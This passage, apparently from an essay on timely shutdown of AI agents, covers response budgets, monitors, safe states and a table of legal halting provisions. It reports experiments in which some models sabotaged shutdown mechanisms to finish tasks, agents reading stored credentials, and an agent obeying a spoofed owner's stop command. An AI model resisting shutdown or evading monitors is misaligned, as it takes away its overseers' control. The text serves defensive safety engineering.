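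No physical law fixes how fast an agent can do harm. A tank fills no faster than its pipe allows, but an agent may speed up after a software update or find a way to send records in bulk. An estimate based on its past speed could be wrong by the next day, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. The best response is to limit the agent's speed instead of predicting it. A response budget calculated from that limit is valid for as long as the agent cannot get around it. Perez makes a similar point about trains, where no rule can shorten the braking distance but a speed limit can keep that distance adequate.

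Harmful events are also harder to list for an agent than for a plant. Someone may define the harm as 5,000 misdirected records and overlook a single record that reveals where a witness is hiding. The response budget for that record is zero, so only a check before sending would help. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) offers a more systematic way to search for harmful events. It divides an agent system into layers, from its mission to its physical actions, and checks each layer for corruption, delay, omission, replay and abuse of the connections between layers. This resembles a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and, like one, covers only what the team can imagine.

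Risk analyses in physics can also underestimate the worst case. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow substantially above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, according to Sakharov. But engineers can at least estimate the energy stored in a magnet or a reactor. The nearest equivalent for an agent is everything its permissions allow it to do, so narrowing those permissions protects against harms nobody has listed.

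Monitors that look for patterns may also catch some unlisted harms. In *SafetyDrift*, a 2026 study that Perez cites, a monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every 10 seconds, the average warning is 37 seconds, which may be enough for an automatic pause but is too short for most people to respond.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. If it stops after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another, the books will be wrong. Engineers have the same problem with walking robots that fall over if they lose power. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess the equipment that sends the stop command, but not the robot's reaction to it.

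A designer can define a safe state for the agent and include the time to reach it in the response budget. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a possible safe state. The agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. If the records agent needed an extra minute to do this, then at 200 records a minute a person would have 19 minutes to respond instead of 20. At 2,000 a minute, even the automatic stop would finish 48 seconds too late. The designer would then have to split the work into smaller pieces that the agent can finish faster, or rely on the rate limit.

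A monitor may share the agent's faults, particularly if both use the same language model. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful run in ten. If they fail independently, both miss one in a hundred. If 5 percent of harmful runs fool both for the same reason, Sakharov's formula for a common cause gives:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

The pair then misses six times as many harmful runs as it would if the two failed independently. A counter that does not use a language model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, but it cannot judge whether a recipient is the right one, so it will also stop some legitimate bulk mailings. Using the counter for the automatic stop and the language model for earlier warnings would combine their strengths. A designer still has to check whether both depend on the same log or the same service for revoking access.

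An agent may work against the stop, and this objection has the least satisfactory answer. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, one of the lowest rates for any type of misbehaviour measured.

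Perez replies that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Whatever the model writes, the company can cancel that program's password or cut its connection. This is a good argument for placing the stop outside the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. But the company can revoke only the access it knows about, and the OpenAI agents in July had read stored credentials before responders began to stop them.

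An agent that has stolen credentials may cause the harm by a route that the calculation left out, which makes the budget unreliable. The method therefore best suits agents that make mistakes within known limits. Where deliberate resistance is plausible and the harm would be severe, it is safer to assume that people will have no time to respond, and to contain the agent before it starts.

Agents can also obey a stop command from someone with no authority to give it. In a case Perez reports, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop command therefore needs some proof of who sent it, and the stopping time should include the time this check takes.

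### What laws and laboratories require

Seven of the instruments in Perez's survey contain binding halting provisions, and he reproduces them all. None of these provisions sets a time limit in seconds or minutes. Several of the laws he surveyed had passed but were not yet in force.

| Law | Requirement | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can interrupt a high-risk system, and it halts in a safe state | None |
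| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a high-risk system that breaks the rules | "Immediately" |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The operator corrects, withdraws or recalls a risky system when the authority requires it | At most 15 working days |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | "Promptly" |
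| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users activate an emergency shutdown at an agency's request to prevent imminent harm | None |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes the licence of a customer who removes the system's ability to label its output | 96 hours |

China's two sets of measures and South Korea's newer AI law make up the rest of the seven. The limits set in days are suitable for withdrawing a product but would be far too long for a fault in a running agent.

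Article 14 comes closest to the subject, but it requires a way to stop the system without requiring that anyone be able to use it in time. A provider could fit the 2,000-records-a-minute agent with a working stop button that nobody could press within 12 seconds. The Act also does not define a safe state. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down a running system and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

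The laboratories' main safety frameworks deal mostly with decisions about development and release. According to Perez, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain commitments to delay or withhold a model but no provision for halting one already running. In its *Responsible AI Standard* (2022), Microsoft asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn its features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. This time is the stopping time in the calculation, but the standard sets no upper limit on it.

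OpenAI goes further by setting a one-hour target for pausing after a severe alert, but the target is the same whatever the agent is doing. An hour would be plenty for an agent that needs a day to do serious harm, but far too long for either version of the records agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* leaves the thresholds for intervention to the deploying organisation and says they should be proportionate to the severity of the problem. An engineer would also make them depend on how fast the agent can act.
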